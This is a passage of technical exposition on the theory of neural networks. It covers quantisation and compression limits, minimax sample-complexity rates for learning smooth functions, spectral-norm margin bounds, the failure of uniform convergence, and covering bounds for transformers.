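| Proper quantisation | from log(W)/L to L·log W | 1/(W²Lb) |
| Over-quantisation | above L·log W | 1/(W²L² log W) |

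For W = L = 100, the first regime is empty, and extra bits help until b is about 660. A shallow, wide network has a much narrower useful range. With W = 1,000 and L = 3, the boundaries are at roughly 3 and 30 places.

Past the upper boundary, rounding the best real-valued network adds less error than that network already has, so only a larger architecture can reduce the error. Li and colleagues contrast this plateau with the error of networks that use their special activation, which keeps falling as the number of bits increases, even at a fixed network size.

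In the middle regime, the total number of stored bits determines the error up to a constant, so halving the bits per weight and doubling the number of weights through extra depth leaves the order of the error unchanged. Ou and colleagues also show that a network with m·b binary places per weight can be converted to one with b places that computes the same function and is 16 times as wide and m + 2 times as deep. Converting a network with W = L = 100 from 64 places to 8 gives width 1,600 and depth 1,000, which takes about 320 times as many bits in total. This factor is at most 768 for any m, so the conversion preserves the order of memory use but doesn't save memory.

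### Why trained networks compress anyway

Trained networks can be compressed far more than these worst-case limits suggest. *Width-Independent Compressibility of Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Wang and Ziyin, 2026) summarises earlier work in which engineers stored language models' weights in four bits, removed rows and columns from weight matrices, or dropped entire layers while largely preserving the models' capabilities. In the worst case, rounding needs 681 bits even for a much smaller network.

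The covering limits apply when smaller or lower-precision networks must replace the original at every setting of its weights. For W = L = 100, the packing behind the lower bound contains functions with heights of up to about 10^32, and the replacements would have to match all of them to within a small fixed error. A network that classifies images or predicts text does not need such precision.

The counting argument can rule out accurate compression for almost every network in a packing. Suppose a packing contains 2^1000 networks that are more than 2ε apart, and the compressed format has 2^500 states. Each state lies within ε of at most one packed network, so at most one in 2^500 of the packed networks has a compressed version within ε. Compression works in practice because training leads to networks quite unlike a typical member of such a packing.

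The other difference is that the theorems measure the gap between two functions over the whole input cube, whereas engineers measure the loss or accuracy on data. Near a minimum of the loss, replacing weights w by rounded weights r raises the loss by about ½(r − w)ᵀH(r − w), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If the loss is flat in some direction, rounding errors in that direction barely raise it, even if they change the outputs on inputs that never occur in the data.

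*QUASAR* (Counathe, Athiwaratkun and colleagues, 2026) bases a compression method on this formula. Simply rounding a finished language model's weights to fewer than four bits sharply degrades its performance, so the method continues training while the model computes with rounded weights. Small groups of weights, commonly 32 or 128, share a scale and an offset. At every training step, the method tries 15 clipping ranges for each group and fits the scale and offset by weighted least squares. Parameters with larger recent squared gradients count more in the fit, because these squared gradients are an easily computed substitute for the diagonal of H.

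At two bits per weight, this raised average accuracy over the best competing method of the same kind by 13.3 percentage points when the rounded model learned to imitate the original, and by 10.9 points when it trained on mathematical reasoning data. At four bits, a version of Google's Gemma-4 E4B model distilled on about 600 million tokens was 1.8 points more accurate on average than Google's own four-bit version. Its KL divergence, which measures how far its output probabilities are from the original's, was 66% lower.

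These figures compare quantised models with one another, so they show progress in the methods but not how much quantisation reduces accuracy. Counathe and colleagues also cite evidence that rounding errors can accumulate over long contexts, and that quantised models can differ from the originals in behaviour and bias. A small loss on a benchmark doesn't mean that a quantised model computes nearly the same function as the original.

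### A width set by the number of inputs

Wang and colleagues prove a compression guarantee that holds at every input in a bounded region, but only for one fixed network at a time. The activation must be analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series near each point. Sigmoid, tanh and GELU are analytic, but ReLU is not, because its slope jumps at zero.

The construction removes units from one hidden layer at a time. Each unit's output is a function of the network's d inputs, and such a function has (d + j)!/(d!·j!) partial derivatives up to order j at the origin. If the layer has more units than that, their lists of derivatives are linearly dependent. One can then keep at most that many units and recompute their outgoing weights so that the layer's total output has the same derivatives up to order j as before. The error is the tail of a Taylor series, which shrinks geometrically in j if the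 inputs lie well inside the region where the series converges.

Reaching an error of ε therefore requires a width of order (log(1/ε))^d. The original width doesn't appear in this formula, although it can enter through constants that depend on the size of the weights.

The experiments applied the construction to networks with two inputs and three hidden layers of 512 sigmoid units, trained to fit a smooth function on a disc. A compressed network was acceptable if its mean squared error was at most 5% above the original's. Over five training runs, the median width that met this criterion was 28. The number of parameters fell 304-fold, from about 527,000 to about 1,700, without further training. All of these networks violated the theorem's condition on the radius of convergence, so the method worked even where the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

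Two inputs are a favourable case because the required width grows quickly with dimension. Common image datasets have estimated intrinsic dimensions of about 10 to 50. Matching derivatives up to order five would take 3,003 units per layer in 10 dimensions and about 3.5 million in 50. The theorem also requires the inputs to lie exactly on a low-dimensional set, whereas real images are at best close to one.

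The guarantee is consistent with the slower approximation rates for rough functions because its constants depend on the network being compressed. Approximating a function with a crease requires a sequence of different networks as the error ε shrinks. If their incoming weights stay small enough for the theorem to apply, their outgoing weights must grow exponentially in 1/ε, which increases the bound on the compressed width.

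Metric entropy suggests that the exponent d is natural. Classes of analytic functions of d variables typically have entropy of order (log(1/ε))^(d+1), and networks with P well-behaved parameters have entropy of at most about P·log(1/ε), so P should be at least of order (log(1/ε))^d. Wang and colleagues call this comparison heuristic. They warn that the number of parameters can't be treated as a code length without bounded parameter ranges, finite precision or a regular map from parameters to functions.

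The 304-fold reduction is therefore in the count of numbers, not bits. The construction can multiply a layer's outgoing weights by as much as the number of units it keeps, and the theorem does not limit the precision those weights need. In 1999, Vitaly Maiorov and Allan Pinkus constructed an analytic, S-shaped activation with which networks of two hidden layers and fixed width can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any accuracy. So no lower bound on width can hold for every analytic activation unless it also restricts the size or precision of the weights.

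## How many examples a network needs to learn a smooth function

The approximation results assume that whoever sets the weights knows the target function completely, but a learner has only a finite number of examples, usually with some error in each. For smooth functions, covering numbers give an upper bound on the number of examples needed, and packing numbers give a lower bound that holds for any method. The two bounds agree up to constant factors.

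### The regression problem

The learner has n noisy examples (X_i, Y_i) of an unknown function f on the D-dimensional unit cube, where Y_i = f(X_i) + ξ_i. The inputs X_i are independent draws from a distribution P, and the noise terms ξ_i are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The learner fixes a class of networks and picks the network g in that class with the smallest average squared error on the examples, (1/n)·Σ(Y_i − g(X_i))².

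In this section, we judge g by its squared error, which is the squared L² distance between g and f, averaged over inputs from P. The minimax rate is the smallest squared error, as a function of n, that any method can guarantee for every f in a given set.

### Why a finite cover controls every candidate

Suppose first that the learner chooses among finitely many functions, one of which is f. Consider a wrong candidate g at L² distance Δ from f, measured at the n sampled inputs. Expanding the squares shows that the average loss of g minus the average loss of f is

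Δ² − (2/n)·Σ ξ_i (g(X_i) − f(X_i)).

The learner chooses g over f only if the noise makes g's training error lower than f's. The noise sum, including its factor of 2/n, is normal with standard deviation 2σΔ/√n, so it would have to exceed its mean by Δ√n/(2σ) standard deviations, which happens with probability at most exp(−nΔ²/(8σ²)).

This bound holds for a candidate fixed in advance, but the learner picks g after seeing the examples. The union bound covers every possible choice, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With N candidates, the probability that any candidate at distance Δ or more from f fits the examples better than f does is at most N·exp(−nΔ²/(8σ²)). This becomes small once Δ² is somewhat larger than 8σ²·ln N / n.

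With σ = 1, 10,000 examples and N = 1,000 candidates, the squared error is below 0.0092 with probability 99%. With a million candidates, the bound rises by only 60%, to 0.0147, because it depends on N through log N.

A network class with real-valued weights has infinitely many members, so we apply the union bound to a cover. If every network lies within η of some member of the cover in the sup norm, replacing a network by that member changes its average loss by at most a constant times η. Clipping the outputs to a fixed range bounds this constant and ensures that distances at the sampled inputs are close to distances under P.

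The class may not contain f either, which adds the approximation error. Ou and Bölcskei combine the pieces as follows. If some network in the class lies within ε of f in L², and the learner's average loss is within ε² of the smallest possible, then the expected squared error is at most

C·(ε² + (ln N(ε²) + 1)/n).

Here N is the sup-norm covering number of the network class, and C depends on the noise level and the range of the functions. The cover has radius ε² because the loss changes in proportion to the radius. For networks with bounded weights, this finer radius has little effect on the bound, since their entropy depends on ε only through log(1/ε).

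### Balancing the two errors

A larger network reduces the first term and increases the second. For the Hölder class, networks with W²L² log W of order ε^(−D/s) reach an approximation error of order ε, and their entropy has the same order. The bound is then ε² + ε^(−D/s)/n, up to constants. The two terms are equal when ε^(2+D/s) = 1/n, which gives a squared error of order

n^(−2s/(2s+D)).

For Lipschitz functions of ten variables, the rate is n^(−1/6). Ignoring constants, a squared error of 0.01 takes 10^12 examples. The best network for that many examples is the one of width and depth 210 from the approximation example, which has about 100,000 examples per weight. Increasing the width and depth to 1,100 would halve the approximation error, but the entropy term would rise from 0.01 to about 10, which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything.

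### A limit on every learning method

The lower bound starts from a packing of functions that are all more than 2δ apart in L². One of them, chosen at random, generates n examples. If a learning method returns an estimate within δ of the true function, the true function is the packed function nearest to the estimate, so the method has identified it. A method that cannot identify the function must therefore have an error of at least δ.

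Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, bounds the probability of identifying it. If the packing has M members and the examples carry on average at most I bits of information about the choice, then any method picks the wrong function with probability at least

1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M.

In *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, Scarlett and Cevher (2019) describe Fano's inequality as the oldest tool for proving impossibility results and perhaps still the most widely used. These results hold for any method, regardless of how much computing time it uses.

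The Gilbert-Varshamov construction gives 3.5 million sign patterns for sums of 100 tents on the unit interval, so identifying one pattern takes 21.7 bits. With normal noise of standard deviation σ, n examples provide at most n·‖f‖²/(2σ²) nats of information about functions of L² norm ‖f‖. Each sum of tents has a squared norm of only 0.0000083, so a million examples with σ = 1 provide at most about 6 bits. By Fano's inequality, any method given these examples picks the wrong pattern at least 67% of the time, averaged over the patterns.

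Any two of these functions are at least 0.0029 apart in L², so the expected squared error is at least 1.4 × 10^(−6) for some Lipschitz function. For a million examples, n^(−2/3) is 10^(−4), which is about 70 times larger than this bound. The ratio does not grow with n.

For general s and D, the packing consists of sums of about h^(−D) bumps of height h^s. The pattern of bumps contains on the order of h^(−D) bits, and n examples provide at most on the order of n·h^(2s) bits about it. No method can recover the pattern when n·h^(2s) is a small fraction of h^(−D). The two quantities become comparable at h = n^(−1/(2s+D)), where the squared error is of order h^(2s) = n^(−2s/(2s+D)). This rate matches the upper bound.

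Stone established this rate in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression* (1982), before neural networks were common in statistics. He stated it for the unsquared error, as n^(−s/(2s+D)), and showed that it is the same in every L^q norm with finite q. In the sup norm, the optimal rate is slightly slower, with n replaced by n/log n.

The lower bound also holds in harder settings. *Minimaxity in Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2026) uses it for data that an adversary may have corrupted, since the adversary can always leave the data alone.

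### From one packing to a general rule

The sums of tents suit Fano's inequality because they are all close to the zero function. A largest packing of the whole class would also contain functions that are far apart. Those are easy to tell apart from examples, so the bound on the information would be too large. One remedy is to pack only a small ball, as *Characterizing the minimax rate of nonparametric regression under bounded star-shaped constraints* (2024) does.

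Yuhong Yang and Andrew Barron found another in 1999, which uses a cover to bound the information. If N functions cover the packing at radius ε, the examples carry at most ln N natural units about which member of the cover is near the true function, and at most nε²/(2σ²) beyond that. Their rule for the minimax rate κ² is

κ² = ln M(κ)/n,

where M is the L² packing number of the target class. The rule requires the entropy to grow by at least a constant factor whenever the tolerance shrinks by some fixed factor. Hölder classes satisfy this condition.

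The entropy of analytic functions grows only like a power of log(1/ε). This growth would suggest an error rate of (log n)^(D+1)/n, but *Approximation of Analytic Functions by ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) gives the true rate as (log n)^D/n, using a packing and Fano's inequality for the lower bound. Both rates are close to 1/n, the usual rate for a model with a fixed number of parameters.

### What the rate costs in data

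Since the squared error falls like n^(−2s/(2s+D)), halving it takes 2^((2s+D)/(2s)) times as many examples.

| Variables D | Smoothness s | Rate | Data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | n^(−2/3) | 2.8 times |
| 10 | 1 | n^(−1/6) | 64 times |
| 10 | 10 | n^(−2/3) | 2.8 times |
| 100 | 1 | n^(−1/51) | 2.3 × 10^15 times |

For Lipschitz functions of ten variables, halving the error (not the squared error) takes 4,096 times as many examples. A factor of 1,024 comes from the increase in the number of bits needed to describe the function. The remaining factor of 4 arises because each example gives less information for telling apart functions that are closer together.

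### How the logarithmic gap closed

For years, the upper bounds for networks exceeded Stone's rate by powers of log n. *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2020) came within a factor of (log n)³ of that rate for every s and D, using sparse networks with weights of at most 1 and depth of order log n. At this depth, the entropy bound allows on the order of (log n)² bits for each nonzero weight, far more than the target function requires.

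Logarithmic factors can make a bound useless in practice. For Lipschitz functions of ten variables with values between −1 and 1, always predicting zero gives a squared error of at most 1. Ignoring constants, an error bound of (ln n)³·n^(−1/6) falls below 1 only when the number of examples, n, exceeds about 10^34.

Ou and Bölcskei removed the logarithmic factors from the error bound for Lipschitz functions of one variable. The best earlier bound for fully connected networks had a factor of (log n)^6, which is about 7 million at n = 1,000,000. It relied on networks with very large weights, so its proof had to bound the complexity of the class using the VC dimension. Ou and Bölcskei's approximating networks have weights of at most 1, which let them use covering numbers instead. They fix the width and let the depth grow like n^(1/6). The approximation error is then of order n^(−1/3) and the entropy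 of order n^(1/3), so the two terms of the bound, the squared approximation error and the entropy divided by n, are both of order n^(−2/3).

In October 2026 Nagler removed the remaining logarithmic factors for every s and D. They came from constructions that needed slightly larger networks than the entropy of the targets requires, and his approximation theorem eliminates that excess. Substituting the theorem into Ou and Bölcskei's bound gives the rate n^(−2s/(2s+D)) for every input distribution. The width W and depth L can take any values for which W²L² log W is of order n^(D/(2s+D)).

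### Trading width against weight size or precision

Li and colleagues had already reached the rate without logarithms for s ≤ 1, using their special activation instead of the ReLU. At a fixed depth of 19 hidden layers, networks with b bits per weight have a squared error of at most order

(W²b)^(−2s/D) + W²b/n.

Both terms of the error bound depend on the width W and the bits per weight b only through W²b, so every combination with W²b of order n^(D/(2s+D)) achieves the minimax rate. For Lipschitz functions of ten variables and 10^12 examples, W²b must be about 10^10, ignoring constants. This requires a width of about 71,000 with 2 bits per weight, or about 18,000 with 32 bits. At the minimum width of 23, each weight would need about 19 million bits.

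A second curve describes the tradeoff between width and weight size. If no weight exceeds B in absolute value, the condition is that W² log(eWB) is of order n^(D/(2s+D)). The curve runs from B = 1, where only the width grows with n, to a network of fixed size, where log B grows in proportion to n^(D/(2s+D)).

ReLU networks of fixed depth can trade width for larger weights only up to a point, because at a fixed width their approximation error eventually stops improving as the weights grow. Using a known bound on their pseudo-dimension, Li and colleagues obtain the rate with n replaced by n/log n.

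### When the target is itself a network

The minimax argument also applies to functions that are not smooth in the Hölder sense. *Minimax Lower Bounds for Ridge Combinations Including Neural Nets* (Klusowski and Barron, 2017) applies it to networks with one hidden layer of sine units and bounded sums of absolute weights. Each function in the packing is the sum of a different selection of equally weighted sine waves. The waves are orthogonal, so the distance between two functions depends only on how many waves they do not share. The resulting lower bound falls like 1/√n and depends only logarithmically on the input dimension when that dimension is large.

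Golestaneh, Taheri and Lederer (2024), in *How Many Samples Are Needed to Train a Deep Neural Network?*, extended the approach to deep ReLU networks. In their target networks, the absolute values of the weights into each first-layer unit sum to at most 1, and the absolute values of all weights after the first layer have a bounded sum. The inputs are normally distributed. If all weights after the first layer are nonnegative, the later ReLUs change nothing, so the deep network computes a weighted sum of its first-layer units.

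The packing uses this simplification. Each function picks k of the D inputs and averages their positive parts, scaled by a factor V that grows with the weight limit. A coding argument gives about the square root of the number of possible selections, any two of which differ in at least k/5 places. The squared distances are then at least of order V²/k, so the log of the packing number at distance δ is at least of order (V/δ)²·log D. Setting this equal to nδ² gives a lower bound on the squared error of order

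V·√(log D / n).

Halving the squared error therefore takes four times the data, compared with twice for linear regression. An earlier upper bound for similar networks has the same 1/√n rate up to logarithms. The packing behind the lower bound requires k to be at most D/10, and k grows like √(n/log D), so for fixed weight limits the argument covers sample sizes only up to about D² log D. For MNIST images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, this is about 4 million examples, ignoring constants.

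Golestaneh and colleagues also trained networks on growing subsets of MNIST, two other image datasets and a housing-price dataset. They fitted the curves c + α/√n and c + β/n to the test errors, and the first fitted the image results better for every architecture they report. This is evidence against a 1/n rate, but comparing only two curves cannot establish that the exponent is 1/2.

Similar upper and lower bounds exist for transformers in a very different problem. Kawata and Suzuki (2026), in *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory*, consider a model that must select one document from a mixture and predict a number from it, where each document is a probability distribution over tokens. Their upper and lower bounds on the squared error both have the form exp(−c·(log n)^a) with the same a < 1, though the constants c may differ. Both bounds fall more slowly than any negative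 power of n, even though the paper assumes very smooth distributions.

### What the rates leave out

Minimax rates describe the hardest function in a class. The functions in the packing have independent random bumps on every small cube, so knowing one part of the function doesn't help predict the rest. Few real prediction problems are likely to resemble this. Ma and Yang conclude that rates based on smoothness alone cannot explain the success of deep learning on high-dimensional data.

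Structure in the target can greatly change the rate. Schmidt-Hieber studied functions built by composing simpler functions, each of which depends on only a few variables. For example, sparse ReLU networks learn a sum of ten Lipschitz functions, each of a different variable, at the rate n^(−2/3), up to logarithms. Halving the squared error then takes about 2.8 times the data, compared with 64 times for general Lipschitz functions of ten variables. He also proved that wavelet estimators, a classical method, are slower by a power of n on some compositions of this kind. Bauer and Kohler (2019), in *On Deep Learning as a Remedy for the Curse of Dimensionality*, had earlier shown that networks fitted by least squares can avoid the curse of dimensionality under a related assumption.

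Other assumptions have similar effects. For spectral Barron functions, whose Fourier transforms have a bounded moment of order s, Ma and Yang prove a squared-error rate of n^(−(D+2s)/(2D+2s)) for n examples, up to logarithmic factors. With s = 1 and D = 10, halving the squared error takes about 3.6 times as many examples.

The upper bounds also assume that training finds a network whose loss on the examples is close to the smallest possible. Nagler's theorem allows the loss to exceed that minimum by an amount of order n^(−2s/(2s+D)), the same order as the final squared error. Schmidt-Hieber shows that, up to logarithms, a method achieves the optimal rate if and only if its excess loss is this small. He does not show that gradient descent meets this condition, but he cites a heuristic from the physics of disordered magnets suggesting that most local minima have a loss close to the global minimum.

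The entropy term is informative only if the entropy of the network class is much smaller than the number of examples. AlexNet, an image classifier, has 60 million weights and 1.2 million training images. Even with one bit per weight, the entropy of its class could be as large as 35 times the number of examples. Schmidt-Hieber's theorem allows networks with more weights than examples, but only because most of the weights are zero, so the number of nonzero weights replaces the total in the bound.

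## Weight norms and smoothness in networks that fit their training data

Bounds that count weights give no useful guarantee when a network has more weights than training examples, yet many such networks predict well on new data. Researchers have looked for smaller covers by considering only networks whose weight matrices have small norms, because training may reach only those. They have also considered only smooth functions, those with a small Lipschitz constant, because these have little freedom to fit noise.

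### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. A small version of the Inception network, with 1,649,402 weights, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on test images, about chance level. Trained on the true labels with the same settings, it again reached 100% on the training images, and it reached 85.75% on test images. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

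An error bound that depends only on the architecture, the number of examples and the training accuracy has the same value for both CIFAR-10 networks. The bound must be at least 90% to hold for the network with 90% test error, so it cannot explain why the other has a test error of only 14%.

A network can memorise labels without being large. Zhang and colleagues show that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct points in d dimensions. The network projects the points onto a line so that no two coincide, then draws a piecewise linear function through the labels, using one hidden unit for each change in slope. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions, this takes 103,072 weights.

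Fitting the training labels also leaves a network's outputs on other inputs largely undetermined. According to *Memorization in image classification* (2026), networks that perfectly memorise the same random labels differ substantially on unseen inputs.

### Maurey's argument for one weight matrix

*Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) replaced the number of weights with two norms of each weight matrix. The spectral norm, s, is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The other norm, b, is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the incoming weight vectors of the layer's units.

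Their cover only has to be accurate on the n training inputs. A layer's outputs on these inputs (before the ReLU) form a table with one row per input and one column per unit. This table is a weighted sum of simple tables, each of which has the values of one input coordinate, rescaled to unit size, in one unit's column and zeros elsewhere. With d input coordinates and m units, there are 2dm simple tables, counting both signs. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the absolute values of the coefficients add up to at most br, where r is the root-mean-square length of the inputs.

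An argument of Bernard Maurey, which Gilles Pisier published in 1980, approximates such a sum with a few of its terms. We draw k simple tables at random, each with probability proportional to its coefficient, and multiply their average by br. The result equals the target on average, and its expected squared distance from the target is at most (br)²/k. At least one possible draw does no worse than the average, so some list of k simple tables gives an approximation within br/√k. There are at most (2dm)^k lists. Setting the error equal to ε gives

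ln N(ε) ≤ (br/ε)² · ln(2dm), with (br/ε)² rounded up.

Barron's approximation result for networks with one hidden layer uses the same random averaging.

For a matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, a tolerance of a tenth of br takes 100 draws, or about 2,100 bits, although the matrix has a million entries. That tolerance is too loose for some matrices. In a rotation, each unit's incoming weights have length 1, so b is 1,000, but the outputs are as long as the inputs. Keeping the error to a tenth of the output's length takes 100 million draws, or 2.1 billion bits, whereas rounding each entry achieves the same accuracy with about 13 million bits. Maurey's cover is small when a few units have most of the weight, or when a coarse approximation is enough.

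### Carrying the cover through the layers

To cover a whole network, Bartlett and colleagues first cover the outputs of the first matrix. They apply the ReLU to each member of this cover, then cover the products of the second matrix with each result, and continue this way through the remaining layers. The sizes of the covers multiply, so their logarithms add.

Each layer's tolerance depends on its position. As in the rounding argument, later layers can enlarge an error, here by at most the product of their spectral norms. In the same way, the inputs to a layer are at most r times the product of the earlier spectral norms. Choosing the tolerances to make the total cover as small as possible gives

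ln N(ε) ≤ (rR/ε)² · ln(2W²),

R = s₁s₂⋯s_L · ((b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3))^(3/2).

R is the spectral complexity of the network. Width and depth directly affect the bound only through the logarithm and the sum over layers, although larger matrices usually have larger norms. This entropy bound grows like 1/ε² as ε shrinks, whereas the bound from counting weights grows only like log(1/ε).

One can also measure b from a fixed reference matrix instead of from zero. For residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input, the natural reference is the identity matrix.

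### Dudley's integral and the margin

The Rademacher complexity of a function class measures how well the class can match random labels. It is computed by giving each training input a random sign, finding the function in the class whose outputs correlate best with the signs, and averaging that correlation over all sign patterns. With high probability, the test loss of every function in the class exceeds its training loss by at most twice this complexity plus a term of order 1/√n. If the class can memorise random labels, the complexity is close to 1 and the bound gives no information.

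A single cover at tolerance ε bounds the Rademacher complexity by roughly ε + √(ln N(ε)/n). If the entropy is A²/ε² for some constant A, the best choice of ε gives a bound of order √A · n^(−1/4). Richard Dudley's entropy integral improves on this by using covers at every scale. It approximates a function by a member of a coarse cover, then adds a correction that leads to a member of a cover twice as fine, and repeats. A correction at scale ε has size at most 3ε and takes at most N(ε)² different values, so its largest correlation with random signs is at most 6ε√(ln N(ε)/n). Adding the corrections shows that, for functions with values between 0 and 1 and any α > 0, the Rademacher complexity is at most

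4α + (12/√n) · ∫ √(ln N(ε)) dε, with ε running from α to 1.

When the entropy is A²/ε², every correction contributes 6A/√n. The number of corrections needed grows only like log n, so the total is of order A·(log n)/√n. Halving the bound takes about four times as much data instead of sixteen times as much.

To apply this to classification, one needs a loss that changes gradually with the network's output. A classifier has one output per class and predicts the class with the largest. Its margin on an example is the output for the correct class minus the largest other output, so it makes an error when the margin is negative. Bartlett and colleagues use a loss that is 1 for margins of zero or less, 0 for margins of at least γ, and linear in between. This loss changes by at most 2/γ per unit change in the outputs, so a cover of the outputs is also a cover of the losses at a tolerance 2/γ times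 as large. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test error is then at most

(fraction of training examples with margin below γ) + rR·ln(W)/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n),

up to constants and further logarithmic factors. This holds for all networks and all γ at once.

The formula contains R/γ, so rescaling the network doesn't change the bound. For example, doubling the last weight matrix doubles both R and every margin, so the ratio stays the same. In the thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), Vaishnavh Nagarajan points out that a margin bound without this normalisation would not be valid.

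To test the measure, Bartlett and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels, without weight decay or other regularisation. The product of spectral norms was higher for random labels. During training it rose with the gap between test and training error and kept growing after the gap levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed this later growth. The raw margins were similar for true and random labels, but after division by spectral complexity and input size they were clearly smaller for random labels.

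Normalised margins were also much larger for networks trained on MNIST's handwritten digits than for those trained on CIFAR-10, a harder dataset. However, the margins on CIFAR-100, which has similar images in 100 classes, were about as small as those on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues consider this consistent with the large test error on CIFAR-100, but a network can generalise to some extent from CIFAR-100 and not at all from random labels.

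### How large the bounds are, and what they predict

An error bound above 1 is vacuous, because no classifier can be wrong more than 100% of the time. With explicit constants, the middle term of the margin bound is 72·rR·ln(2W)·ln(n)/(γ√n). Suppose a network of depth 5 and width 1,024 is trained on 60,000 inputs, all of length r. No margin can exceed √2·r times the product of the spectral norms, and R is at least 5^(3/2) times that product if b is measured from zero. The middle term is therefore at least 195, whatever the weights. Even in this most favourable case, reducing it below 1 would take about ten billion examples.

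A vacuous bound could still rank networks correctly. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using every combination of three values for seven settings such as depth, width and batch size. They stopped training every network at the same loss and compared more than 40 measures with the generalisation gap, the test error minus the training error. They scored each measure with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the measure ranks every pair of networks in the same order as the gap and −1 if it ranks every pair in the opposite order.

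| Measure | τ |
|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 |
| VC dimension bound | −0.251 |
| Path norm | 0.373 |
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.484 |

The spectral measure, which resembles the one in the margin bound, was negatively correlated with the gap instead of positively, as expected. In about 77% of pairs, the network with the larger value had the smaller gap. The correlation was also negative when only one setting varied, most strongly for depth (−0.908). The best measures were based on sharpness, which is how easily small changes to the weights raise the training loss.

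Averages like these can hide failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 of these measures across many pairs of training settings. Each measure always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one comparison.

### When uniform convergence fails

A uniform convergence bound limits the difference between training and test error for all functions in a class at once. The covering arguments above give bounds of this kind. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that uniform convergence itself may be the reason such bounds fail to explain why deep networks generalize.

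Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on increasingly large subsets of MNIST, with a batch size of 1, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell like n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training examples. The product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, and the margin bound and a related one grew like n^0.68. With ten times as much data, the error fell by a factor of 2.7 while the bounds rose by a factor of 4.8. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

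They also constructed a linear classifier for which every uniform convergence bound fails. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which determine its label (1 or −1), and many coordinates of random normal noise. One step of gradient descent from zero gives the classifier a signal part and a noise part, which is the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

We multiply each output by the correct label, so a positive result means a correct prediction. With 1,000 noise coordinates per training example, the signal contributes 4 to this product. On a new input, the noise contributes a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation of about 1, so the error rate is below 1 in 20,000. On a training input, the noise contributes about 32, because the classifier contains that input's own noise vector.

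If the sign of every noise vector in the training set is reversed and the labels are kept, the result for each example becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets the whole set wrong. Because normal noise is symmetric, the reversed set is as likely as the original. A uniform convergence bound may fail on a small fraction δ of possible training sets, but that fraction is too small to include one set from nearly every pair of original and reversed sets. Some classifier with almost no test error therefore gets every example wrong in a set for which the bound must hold, so the bound must be close to 1. This is true even if the class contains only the classifiers that training produces, all of which have tiny test errors, so no choice of cover can make the bound small.

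Nagarajan and Kolter found a similar effect in a trained ReLU network. They drew points uniformly from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to tell the spheres apart. The test error fell like n^(−0.5). They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all of these new points, even though they have the same distribution as the training data. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that gradient descent finds a function that is simple on a large scale but has tiny irregularities near the training points.

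Nagarajan and Kolter state the limits of their result. It concerns two-sided bounds, which also limit how far the training error can exceed the test error, though they know of no existing technique that is purely one-sided. It doesn't rule out useful bounds for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. It doesn't contradict older results on whether a problem is learnable under every distribution, since the construction concerns one algorithm on one distribution.

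Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, obtain a guarantee for networks with one hidden layer and weights between −1 and 1. Suppose that a network with W₀ hidden units classifies every input correctly, with an output of magnitude at least c. A network with W units has room for W/W₀ copies of it and can add up their outputs. The smallest achievable training loss therefore shrinks as W grows, and a network that attains it must classify most training examples confidently. Combining this with a standard Rademacher bound gives an error of at most order

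W₀/(cW) + d(W₀ + c)·√(ln 4d)/(c√n),

plus a term for the confidence level. Extra width and extra data each reduce the error, so a network may have far more weights than examples. The limit on the weights is an explicit restriction, so this doesn't conflict with the failure of uniform convergence in Nagarajan and Kolter's examples. The guarantee is still numerically weak. For d = 784, W₀ = 10, c = 1 and 60,000 examples, the second term is about 100, ignoring constants.

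### Covering bounds for transformers

Self-attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens in the sequence. A longer sequence adds terms to the average without making it larger, so a bound based on weight norms need not grow with sequence length.

In 2022, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues proved covering bounds for multi-layer transformers that depend on the sequence length T only through log T, so going from a thousand tokens to a million doubles this factor. Trauger and Tewari's *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2023) removed the dependence on T by limiting the sum of the absolute values of the entries in each weight matrix. Truong's *On Generalization Error Bounds for Transformers* (2024) proved length-independent bounds for single-layer transformers that fall like 1/√n, where n is the number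 of training examples, improving on the earlier rate of (log n)/√n. Truong's covers also shrink when the weight matrices have low rank. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (2026) gives length-independent bounds for several layers.

These covers assume norm limits set before training. According to *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026), the bound of Edelman and colleagues also contains factors that accumulate across layers, like the product of spectral norms in the margin bound. The 2026 paper develops bounds computed from the trained weights.

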